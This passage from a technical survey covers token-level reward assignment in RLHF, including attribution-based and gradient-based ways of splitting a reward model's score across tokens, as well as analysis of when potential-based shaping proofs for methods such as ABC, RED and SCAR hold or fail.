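| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 | 7.81 |
| LIME, fixed weights | 5.86 | 54.4 | 4.46 | 59.2 | 7.28 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8 | 4.37 | 60.8 | 7.37 |
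| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6 | 4.37 | 56.7 | 7.59 |
| SHAP + attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.9 | 4.48 | 51.1 | 7.71 |
| LIME + attention, tuned | 6.30 | 54.1 | 4.45 | 55.0 | 7.03 |
| SHAP + LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 | 7.61 |
| All three, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 | 7.38 |

The combination of SHAP and LIME did best on three of the five measures and beat the terminal reward on all of them. The evidence for tuning itself is weaker. On HH-RLHF, tuning improved both SHAP and LIME. On UltraFeedback, it lowered the reward for both, but raised the win rate for SHAP and lowered it for LIME. The table has no margins of error. Elsewhere, Koo and colleagues report a margin of about four percentage points for a win rate on a subset of the prompts, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

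The last row shows that the search was incomplete. With all three attributions available, it could have matched the SHAP and LIME combination by setting attention's weight to zero, but it ended with a lower reward on HH-RLHF than the terminal reward produced. Koo and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, since they added weights to tune without adding trials.

They also report that the attribution-based rewards greatly reduced the critic's prediction error during PPO, and take this as evidence that the critic had learned better estimates. Part of this drop may simply reflect the smaller values the critic had to predict. With a terminal reward, the critic must predict the full score from every position. When the rewards are spread over the response, the critic has less of the score left to predict at later positions, so the same relative error produces a smaller absolute error.

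### Whether tuning counts as training

The search doesn't change the reward model's weights and needs no new labels, so Koo and colleagues' method meets the same conditions as ABC, RED and SCAR. It does involve training in a broader sense, because it takes 25 short PPO runs and 2,000 samples to choose the weights. Koo and colleagues say one can think of the search as tuning hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. ABC, RED and SCAR each have a mixing weight that somebody has to choose too, and Bayesian optimisation automates this work.

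The search also learns very little. It chooses at most four weights, which apply to every token of every response. They set how much each attribution counts and contain no information about which words are good. Koo and colleagues suggest that future versions could compute the weights from the policy's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The weights would then depend on the text, and fitting them would amount to training a small token-level reward model.

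## Splitting the score by the reward model's gradients

SCAR needs many runs of the reward model because it measures the effect of missing text directly. P2T (process-to-token) uses the reward model's gradients, which cover all the tokens at once, to estimate the effect of removing each token. Wu and colleagues presented it at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. In October 2026 they posted a revised version with a different formula for the token rewards.

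### From replacement to gradient

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents it at the reward model's input, and let $R(E)$ be the score for the sequence of embeddings $E$. The influence from the "not bad" example is then $I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$. The filler $\varnothing$ is the model's padding token, which normally extends shorter texts so the model can process them alongside longer ones. Measuring every influence exactly in a 500-token response would take 500 extra runs.

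The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} R(E)$ shows how fast the score changes as each entry of the embedding changes slightly. Replacing the token changes its embedding by $e_\varnothing - e_i$. If the score changed at a constant rate all the way, the new score would be

$$R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_\varnothing - e_i).$$

Subtracting this from $R(E)$ gives P2T's estimate:

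$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. For example, suppose embeddings have two entries, the token's embedding is (2, 1), the filler's is (0, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4). The token's embedding minus the filler's is (2, 0.5), so the estimated influence is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

A backward pass computes gradients, as it does when developers train a network. It works back from the score through the layers, and a single pass gives the gradient for every token's embedding. P2T therefore needs one forward pass and one backward pass however long the response is, and it does not change the model's weights.

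Wu and colleagues apply the method to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For a token in step $s$, $R$ is the score of that step, computed from the text up to the end of the step. The token's reward can therefore depend on later words in the same step, but not on later steps. The gradient formula would also work on the score of an ordinary reward model, but all the experiments use process reward models.

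### When the approximation fails

The score may not change at a constant rate between the two embeddings. If $E(\lambda)$ has $e_i + \lambda(e_\varnothing - e_i)$ in position $i$, the exact influence is

$$I_i = \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} R(E(\lambda))^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)\, d\lambda.$$

P2T uses only the gradient at $\lambda = 0$, where the original token is still in place. This approximation is good for small changes, but replacing a token is a large change. The embeddings between the original and its replacement don't belong to any token, so the model never received them as inputs in training.

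The estimate can be wrong when the score saturates. Suppose a process reward model gives the probability that a step is correct, $\sigma(z)$, and $z = 6$, so the probability is 0.998. Replacing one token would lower $z$ to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the token's influence is 0.88. The first-order estimate is only 0.02, because $\sigma$ is almost flat at $z = 6$.

P2T partly avoids this problem because it uses only each token's share of the total influence in a step. The final $\sigma$ multiplies all the gradients by the same small number, which cancels in the shares, leaving each token's estimated effect on $z$. A token that moves $z$ by 8 gets eight times the share of a token that moves it by 1, whereas exact replacement would give it about 200 times as much.

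Saturation inside the network doesn't cancel out, because it affects some tokens more than others. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely reacts to small changes, even if fully replacing a token would redirect its attention. *AtP* (2024) examines the same approximation for replacements of a language model's internal activations. It finds that the gradient misses many real effects, especially in the queries and keys that determine attention weights. To correct this, it recomputes the attention softmax exactly and approximates only the rest of the model.

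*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares gradient estimates with exact replacements for connections between a model's components. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. A constant factor of two would cancel in P2T's shares, but the scatter would still distort them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses the error mathematically and proposes a correction that includes second-order effects. These results concern internal activations, so the errors for token embeddings in a reward model may be larger or smaller.

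Wu and colleagues don't report a comparison between their estimates and exact replacement, although a few hundred responses would be enough for one. The closest test comes from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their method, OAR, weights tokens by their influence on the policy's own probabilities for the final answer. OAR-P puts a padding token in each position in turn and measures the change in these probabilities. OAR-G replaces those runs with one backward pass. These are the averages on mathematics benchmarks after training:

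| Base model | GRPO | Random weights | OAR-G (gradient) | OAR-P (replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |

OAR-G, the gradient version, kept between 74% and 86% of the gain from exact replacement. This is encouraging for P2T, but OAR-G doesn't use P2T's estimate. OAR measures change with a KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. The gradient at that point is also zero, so OAR-G adds random noise to all the embeddings before computing it. The two versions may also have weighted individual tokens differently, even though their training results were similar.

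### Every token keeps the full step score

In the revised version, P2T turns the influences into shares and adds an extra reward to the step's score $R_s$:

$$\tilde r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

Each token in the step gets the full step score, and the tokens divide an additional half of it ($\eta = 0.5$) between them. The rewards in a step with $N_s$ tokens add up to $(N_s + \eta)R_s$, so they total 80.4 for a 100-token step with a score of 0.8. P2T therefore doesn't preserve the step score as the sum of the token rewards. The CVPR version claims that the token rewards add up exactly to the original reward, but its formula also gives every token the full score. Wu and colleagues keep the full score as a baseline because the estimated influences can be noisy.

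They train with GRPO and add the token reward directly to its advantage:

$$\tilde A_i = \hat A + \alpha\, \tilde r_i, \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

Here $\hat A$ is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from whether the final answer is correct. The method doesn't sum the token rewards over the rest of the response, so the large total doesn't inflate the advantages of early tokens.

However, GRPO subtracts the group's average only from the reward for the final answer. It uses the step scores unadjusted, so their zero point matters. Wu and colleagues assume that correct steps score above zero and wrong ones below. If a process reward model output probabilities between 0 and 1, even a step that was almost certainly wrong by its estimate would get a small positive reward, unless developers shifted the scores first.

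The step scores also change the tokens' advantages much more than the split does. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so a wrong response has $\hat A = -1$. In that response, a good early step with a score of 0.9 raises its tokens' advantages to about −0.1, and a wrong step with a score of −0.8 lowers them to about −1.8. The extra share from the split averages only 0.5% of the step score in a 100-token step, though a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 10%. The split makes almost no difference for most tokens, so any benefit has to come from the few with a large share.

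### Why P2T ignores the signs

The gradient estimate also shows whether a token raised or lowered the score, but the formula uses only its size. Wu and colleagues tested a signed alternative,

$$\tilde r_i^{\text{signed}} = R_s + \eta\, \text{sign}(I_i)\, w_i\, |R_s|,$$

which adds to the reward of tokens that raised the score and subtracts from the reward of tokens that lowered it. The CVPR version has a third formula, which puts the signed influences through a softmax:

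$$\tilde r_i^{\text{CVPR}} = R_s + \omega R_s\, \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad \omega = 0.6.$$

We can compare them on the wrong step "3 × 4 = 14", which has a score of −0.8. The influences are made up, and we treat "3 × 4" as one token for brevity.

| Token | Influence | Magnitude | Signed | CVPR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4" | 0.3 | −0.92 | −0.68 | −1.02 |
| "=" | 0.1 | −0.84 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
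| "14" | −0.6 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −0.89 |

The magnitude formula penalises the wrong number most heavily, but it also penalises "3 × 4" more than "=", even though "3 × 4" raised the score more. The signed formula puts the three tokens in the right order. The CVPR formula reverses that order, so in a step with a negative score, the token that raised the score most gets the largest penalty.

The signed formula nevertheless did worse in training, according to the revised version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.6 on seven benchmarks when trained with signs and 53.8 with magnitudes. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative influences don't balance within a step, and leave a better use of the signs to future work. The gradient may also sometimes get the sign wrong, which would move a token's reward in the wrong direction.

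This result is hard to rely on because the CVPR version reports the same two numbers for a different comparison. It gives 52.6 for the single-gradient approximation and 53.8 for an "integrated" one, which presumably averages gradients at several points between the token and the filler. If those labels are correct, the 1.2-point difference reflects the error of the first-order estimate and is not evidence about signs. The better result would also have needed more than one backward pass.

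The versions also differ in $\alpha$, which is 0.1 for Qwen2.5 models in the CVPR version and 1 in the revision. But both report the same benchmark scores for the trained models, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

### Results with process reward models

Wu and colleagues trained five models with GRPO, with and without P2T. ReasonFlux-PRM, a process reward model for long reasoning, scored the steps of the text-only models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME24, a set of competition problems, and the average over seven mathematics benchmarks, including AIME24.

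| Model | AIME24: start | GRPO | With P2T | Average: start | GRPO | With P2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 13.2 | 28.8 | 40.3 | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.3 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 46.7 | 53.7 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

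The fifth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, answers questions about images. With step scores from another model, VisualPRM, its average over five benchmarks rose from 54.9 with GRPO to 57.5 with P2T. P2T improved every model on every benchmark. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the rise from 28.8 to 40.3 means about three and a half more correct answers per attempt at the set.

These comparisons change two things at once. Plain GRPO uses only the correctness of the final answer, while GRPO with P2T also has a process reward model's judgement of every step. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates the two:

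| Rewards | Average |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step scores, the same for every token in a step | 50.6 |
| Final answer and step scores, with P2T's extra shares | 53.8 |

The step scores account for 2.6 points of the average gain and the token split for 3.2. The paper gives this breakdown only for the average, so we don't know how much of the 11.5-point gain on AIME24 came from the token split. If the proportion were the same, it would be about 6 points.

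A gain of 3.2 points is surprisingly large for such a small change to most tokens' rewards. The strength of the split, $\eta$, hardly affected the averages, which were 53.5, 53.8, 53.4 and 53.2 with $\eta$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 0.25, the extra reward averages a quarter of a percent of the step score in a 100-token step, yet it produced nearly the whole gain. This could happen if a few tokens hold most of the influence and matter a great deal. But the results have no margins of error, and Wu and colleagues report no run with the shares shuffled among the tokens of a step, which would show whether it matters which tokens get them.

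The choice of filler made a bigger difference:

| Filler | Average |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn marker | 50.3 |

The split did slightly worse than the step scores alone when it used the end-of-turn marker. Wu and colleagues explain that this marker indicates that the response is complete, so inserting it adds information relevant to the score. The padding token almost never occurs inside a response. The average and zero embeddings are also neutral, but they are artificial inputs that never appeared in the model's training.

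The choice of process reward model mattered about as much. P2T scored 53.8 with ReasonFlux-PRM, 52.4 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 50.0 with Skywork's model. With Skywork's model, it did worse than using ReasonFlux-PRM's step scores without splitting them. On problems with images, replacing VisualPRM with MM-PRM reduced the gain over GRPO from 2.6 points to 0.4.

Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with two other sources of token rewards, starting each run from the same 7-billion-parameter model. PRIME trains a reward model alongside the policy, and SPRO compares the policy's token probabilities with the reference model's. P2T averaged 40.7 on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, SPRO 38.4, PRIME 36.0 and plain GRPO 33.5. P2T again had a process reward model that the others lacked, so its lead doesn't show that gradients divide credit better.

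The same applies to two other results. P2T matched GRPO's best AIME25 accuracy in a third to a quarter of the training steps. It also improved two models that had already finished training on final-answer rewards, adding 6.8 points on AIME24 for one of them. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the second improvement to finer credit because they added no training data, but the process reward model's judgements were new information.

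### Gradients from a judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) uses gradients to split a reward across tokens so that the shares add up to the original reward. The method trains models on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check the answer. A frozen copy of the starting policy judges whether the response meets each criterion by answering "True" or "False", and each criterion met earns a fixed reward.

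Grad2Reward takes the gradient $g_t$ of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to each token's embedding, and turns the products into shares:

$$b_t = g_t^\top e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. The product $g_t^\top e_t$ is P2T's estimate with an all-zero filler, and that filler was one of the weaker choices in Wu and colleagues' test. As in ABC, every share is positive, even for words that made the verdict less likely.

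To justify the formula, Zhang, Lu and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero at once. Under the first-order approximation, the products then add up to the total change in the log-probability. This relies more heavily on the approximation than P2T does, because P2T replaces one token at a time. The approximation also leaves out interactions between words. In "not bad", blanking both words together lowers the score by 1.0, while the effects of blanking each word separately add up to 4.2, so no first-order estimate can match both figures.

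In training, each token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Grad2Reward subtracts the average return over all positions in all the responses to the prompt, then divides by the standard deviation. This normalisation favours early tokens. If every response earns a reward of 1, split equally among its tokens, the returns fall from 1 at the first token to almost 0 at the last and average about 0.5. The first half of each response then gets positive advantages and the second half negative ones, even though all the responses scored the same and ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero.

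The method still beat training on undivided rewards. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 when trained with the method, 65.9 with GRPO, and 67.0 with RuscaRL, a stronger method that also gives one reward per response. All three methods use the same kind of criteria, so the comparison with GRPO better isolates the effect of splitting the reward than P2T's main results do.

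### Token weights that come from the policy

Other recent methods find important tokens without using a reward model's internals. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in which separate program checks each produce a reward, such as one for a database query's format and another for its result. It presents MRTPO, a method for determining which tokens each reward should affect.

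MRTPO runs the policy over its own finished response twice. The first prompt includes the information behind all the rewards, such as an error message or a reference answer. The second leaves out the information behind reward $k$. The distance between the policy's predictions in the two runs, $q_{k,t}$, measures how relevant token $t$ is to that reward. The token's weight is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad \beta = 0.5,$$

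where $\bar q_k$ is the average distance over the response. MRTPO multiplies the response's advantage for reward $k$ by this weight. The weights average one, so they move the advantage between tokens without changing its total.

In one example, the policy queries a table called "telefone", which doesn't exist. Leaving out the error message changes the predictions mostly at that name, so the name gets most of the penalty for the query failing to run.

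On database queries with a 7-billion-parameter model, MRTPO reached an average accuracy of 73.2%, compared with 71.6% for the same training without token weights. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%. The gain therefore depended on which tokens got the weight, which P2T's ablations don't establish for its own method. MRTPO made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

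MRTPO can't replace the methods that split a reward model's score. It needs text that gives the reasons for a reward, which it can add to a prompt or leave out, but a preference-trained reward model outputs only a number.

ARCA, which Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, introduced for models trained with LoRA, uses even less information about the reward. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, the adapter. ARCA computes the last layer's hidden state at each token with the adapter on and off, and weights the token by the size of the difference:

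$$w_t \propto \lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}} - h_t^{\text{base}} \rVert_2.$$

These weights show where training has already changed the policy, which may not be where the response went right or wrong. In a single run on mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 59.0% of 200 test problems correctly with ARCA and 62.0% with equal weights. With four attempts per problem, it solved 68.0% with ARCA and 67.5% with equal weights. Lafuente-Mercado presents the experiment mainly as a test of whether the weights are usefully spread out, and doesn't claim that ARCA improves accuracy.

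## Whether splitting the score changes what the policy learns

The papers on ABC, RED and SCAR each give a proof that dividing the score doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total reward. If the proofs hold, developers can use these splits without the policy learning to maximise something other than the reward model's score. But training changes the probabilities of individual tokens, using an estimate of each token's advantage, rather than comparing whole policies. A split can therefore preserve the best policy and still push some of these probabilities in the wrong direction.

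### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping adds a bonus at each step to make a task easier to learn, but a poorly chosen bonus can change the task. If a robot earns a point for every step towards a door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called the potential, and give the agent the change in potential at each step:

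$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the robot now loses on the way back what it gained on the way there. More generally, the bonuses from any state $s_t$ to the end of the episode telescope, so if every terminal state has a potential of zero, they add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent does in between.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

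$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, which for text means the prompt and the words so far. It also requires all finished responses to a prompt to have the same potential. Otherwise, the bonuses would favour some endings over others.

Wiewiora later showed that shaping is equivalent to choosing different starting values. Suppose two agents each learn a table of $Q$-values by correcting it after every step. One receives the bonuses and starts from a table $Q_0$, while the other receives no bonuses and starts from $Q_0 + \Phi$. Given the same experience, they make the same corrections, so their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents prefer the same actions. A potential is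 therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which learning can correct.

### RED satisfies the theorem

Write $p_t$ for the prefix score $r(x, y_{\le t})$ and $p_0$ for the score of the bare prompt. Let the potential of an unfinished text be its prefix score, and let the potential of a finished response be zero. Adding the shaping bonus to the terminal reward gives

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} 0 + p_t - p_{t-1} & t < T,\\ p_T + 0 - p_{T-1} & t = T.\end{cases}$$

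These are exactly RED's rewards. If developers mix in the terminal reward with weight $1 - \beta_c$, multiplying the potential by $\beta_c$ gives the matching rewards. Li and colleagues name the prefix score as the potential but don't mention that it has to drop to zero at the end. Without that drop, the last token would receive $2p_T - p_{T-1}$, and the total would count the score twice.

They also argue from the totals. RED's rewards add up to the score minus $p_0$, which depends only on the prompt. With the KL penalty included, the best policy is

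$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting $p_0$ from every score for a prompt multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels.

Both arguments are sound. Li and colleagues then write a similar formula for single tokens:

$$\pi(y_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\big((p_t - p_{t-1})/\beta\big).$$

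The token formula is wrong in general because it includes only a token's immediate reward and omits the later rewards that the token makes possible. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference model follows "not" with "bad" (for a score of 1.0) or "good" (for −1.4) half the time each. In the best policy, the weight of the opening "not" is its reference probability times 1.48, the average of $e^{1.0}$ and $e^{-1.4}$. The token formula multiplies the reference probability by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, instead. RED's guarantee doesn't rely on this formula.

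RED fits within the ordinary theory of decision processes and doesn't need a broader one. Each reward depends on two neighbouring states, but the earlier state is just the current text without its last token, so the current text contains everything that determines the reward. Li and colleagues also believe that depending on two states puts RED outside the ordinary theory, so they borrow a framework from RUDDER in which rewards can depend on the whole history.

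### ABC's potential depends on the ending

Chan and colleagues use the same theorem for ABC. Their potential for a text of $t$ tokens is the share of the score that those tokens will receive:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) = r(x,y)\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i.$$

The difference between neighbouring potentials is $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$, as required, but the score and the attention weights come from the finished response. Chan and colleagues make the potential a function of the unfinished text by letting the policy complete the text from that point. Greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most probable token, gives only one completion. They add that the idea extends to sampling if one takes expectations.

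The proof doesn't hold when responses are sampled, as they are in RLHF. With attention shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the potential after "not" would have to be 0.4 when the response turns out to be "not bad" and −0.56 when it turns out to be "not good". The policy is in the same state in both cases, so no function of the state can have both values. Using the expected potential wouldn't reproduce ABC's rewards either. If both endings are equally likely, the expected potential is −0.08, so the shaping bonus for "not" is −0.08 whichever word follows, while ABC gives 0.4 or −0.56.

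The proof doesn't fully hold under greedy decoding either. The theorem compares different actions in the same state, and an action other than the policy's most probable one leads to a different completion, with a different score and different weights. The potentials before and after that action then come from two different responses.

ABC keeps the same best policy for a simpler reason. Its rewards, like those of any sum-preserving split, satisfy

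$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big]$$

for every policy $\pi$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so whichever policy earns the most under one reward also earns the most under the other. It doesn't matter whether the individual rewards depend on later words. This argument also covers ABC without any terminal reward ($\beta = 1$ in its mixing formula), the case that Chan and colleagues excluded from their own proof.

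The totals are equal only if rewards are not discounted. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives at token 200 is worth 0.135 points at token 1, so moving it to token 1 would multiply its value by more than seven. The experiments with ABC, RED and SCAR all use $\gamma = 1$.

The first version of ABC doesn't meet the condition because it adds the attention shares to the full terminal reward, which doubles every score. Doubling wouldn't change the best policy if the score were the only reward. With a KL penalty, it has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the best policy moves further from the reference model.

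### SCAR's proof shows something else

Cao and colleagues state the result for SCAR as a theorem and set out to prove it with a potential. Their proof starts from the difference between SCAR's reward and the usual one. If $\phi_t$ is SCAR's share for token $t$, and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, the difference is

$$F_t = \alpha\,\phi_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y).$$

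They write that they need to show $F_t$ is a difference in potential, but they never give a potential. Instead, they add up $F_t$ over the response, use the efficiency axiom to show that the sum is zero, and conclude that every policy has the same expected total reward as before.

The proof from equal totals is valid, so the theorem about the best policy holds under its own assumptions. No potential could produce SCAR's rewards, so SCAR isn't potential-based shaping, although Cao and colleagues describe it that way in their conclusion. In the running example, "not" gets 1.4 before "bad" and −1.6 before "good", but a potential would have to give it the same bonus both times. Shuyuan Zhang repeats the theorem in his later research proposal.

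The proof also assumes that the empty response has a value of zero. If SCAR's baseline is instead a blank response whose score varies with length, the token rewards no longer add up to the original score, and the best policy can change.

The argument from equal totals also applies to Koo and colleagues' mixtures of attributions and to the shares in Grad2Reward, but not to P2T, whose token rewards add up to many times a step's score.

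### When equal totals are not enough

The standard update for a token counts only the rewards from that token onwards. GAE works this way, and so do most policy-gradient methods. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally safe, because the policy can't change them any more. If the policy is in state $s_t$ and the earlier rewards add up to a fixed number $C$, their average contribution to the update is

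$$C \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = C\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = C\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Omitting $C$ removes noise and introduces no bias, as long as $C$ is fixed before the policy chooses the next token. Prefix-only rewards meet this condition, but retrospective rewards don't, because the next token can change the credit for the tokens before it.

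This can reverse the update. Suppose the policy can follow "not" with either "bad" or "new". "Not bad" scores 1.0 as before, "not new" scores 0.3, and "new" on its own scores 0.4. If "not" is added first, "new" adds $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. If "new" is added first, it adds 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.45.

| Response | Score | Shapley: "not" | Shapley: second word | RED: second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
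| "not bad" | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| "not new" | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Suppose the policy chooses each second word half the time. If we count only the reward from the second word onwards, the average is 0.025, so "bad" has an advantage of −0.425 and "new" has 0.425. The update makes "new" more likely, even though "new" leads to the worse response. The true advantages are 0.35 for "bad" and −0.35 for "new". RED gives exactly these values, because its average for the second word is 0.85.

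A perfect critic wouldn't help, because it would learn to predict the wrong quantity accurately, giving an expected value of 0.025 after "not". With enough training, the policy would always write "new" after "not". The equal-totals theorem would still hold, and "not bad" would still have the higher total under SCAR's rewards. But the update doesn't follow the gradient of that total, because it leaves out the second word's effect on the credit for "not". That credit is 1.55 points higher with "bad" than with "new".

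Mixing in some terminal reward can fix this case. If the Shapley shares have weight $\alpha$, the second word receives $1 - 1.4\alpha$ for "bad" and $0.3 + 0.15\alpha$ for "new". "Bad" receives more than "new" when $\alpha$ is below about 0.45. Cao and colleagues used weights of 0.8 and 1, which are well above that. At 0.8, "bad" would get −0.12 and "new" would get 0.42.

In other cases, mixing in a terminal reward reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the "great" example, the score is 1.0 whether the policy writes the word once or twice. If the policy stops after the first "great", that word gets the whole 1.0 and the end-of-text marker gets nothing. If it writes "great" again, each copy gets 0.5. From the second position onwards, repeating the word earns 0.5 and stopping earns zero, so the update favours the repetition although it adds nothing to the score. The terminal reward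 adds the same amount to both options, so a gap of $0.5\alpha$ remains unless $\alpha$ is zero.

Equal shares create a similar incentive on a larger scale. Suppose a response scores 1 whether it ends at token 50 or token 100. The reward from token 50 onward is $1/50 = 0.02$ if the response ends there and $51/100 = 0.51$ if it continues, so the policy learns to continue. If both responses score −1, it learns to stop. The longer response's total is still 1 because its first 49 tokens get smaller shares, but the update at token 50 doesn't include those shares. Because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, shifting every score by a constant could turn a preference for long responses into a preference for short ones.

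ABC can fail in the same way, but only if the attention shares vary between responses. With fixed shares of 0.4 and 0.6, "bad" gets 0.6 and "new" gets 0.18, which is the right order. If the second word instead gets 20% of the response's attention in "not bad" and 80% in "not new", "bad" gets 0.20 and "new" gets 0.24, so the update again favours the worse response. The damage is smaller when early tokens get almost no credit, as in the film review with the full stop, because there is then little credit for later words to move.

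These constructed cases don't show how often the problem arises in real text. Developers could measure this by sampling several continuations of the same unfinished response, then ranking them by total score and separately by the credit from that point onwards. The split misleads training more when the two rankings disagree more often.

They could also avoid the problem by giving every token the total reward of its response, as the simplest form of REINFORCE does. In the example, "bad" would then get 1.0 and "new" 0.3. But the total is the same however the score is divided, so the split would have no effect. A retrospective split can affect the update only if the update treats tokens differently, and counting rewards from each token onwards introduces the bias.

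### If the advantages don't change, why split the score?

RED avoids this bias, but its guarantee raises a puzzle. In their appendix, Li and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged as well as the best policy. With no discount, the value of each state becomes $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Substituting this into the advantage gives

$$A' = \big[r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = r + V(s') - V(s) = A.$$

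PPO uses only the advantages to update the policy. If the critic were exact, RED would produce the same average update as the terminal reward. Any benefit must therefore come from better estimates of the same advantages.

Likewise, Chan and colleagues didn't necessarily expect ABC to bring large gains in final performance, because the best policy is the same with and without the split. They expected faster and steadier training, and thought it might sometimes lead to a better local optimum (a policy that small changes can't improve).

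The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which no real run reaches. Li and colleagues cite a proof that training converges under standard assumptions, including a learning rate that shrinks in a prescribed way over an unlimited number of steps. Their question-answering runs made three passes through 5,000 prompts. Two rewards with the same best policy can easily have produced different policies by then.

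### How the reward reaches early tokens

The split can make a difference when PPO estimates advantages with GAE. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 in all their PPO runs. At that setting, the terminal reward has a weight of about 0.00004 for a token 200 places from the end, so almost the whole advantage estimate depends on a critic that may still be untrained.

With RED, rewards also arrive at the token itself and just after it. If the critic outputs zero everywhere, the estimate is

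$$\hat A_t = \Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, p_{t+l} + \lambda^{T-t}\, p_T\Big] - p_{t-1}.$$

The bracket is a weighted average of the prefix scores from this token onwards. For a token far from the end, the first 20 scores have 64% of the weight. RED therefore measures how much higher the reward model scores the text over the next few dozen tokens than it did just before this token. This gives early tokens a usable signal from the first update if the prefix scores are informative. If a reward model gives low scores to every unfinished sentence, early updates will also reflect that.

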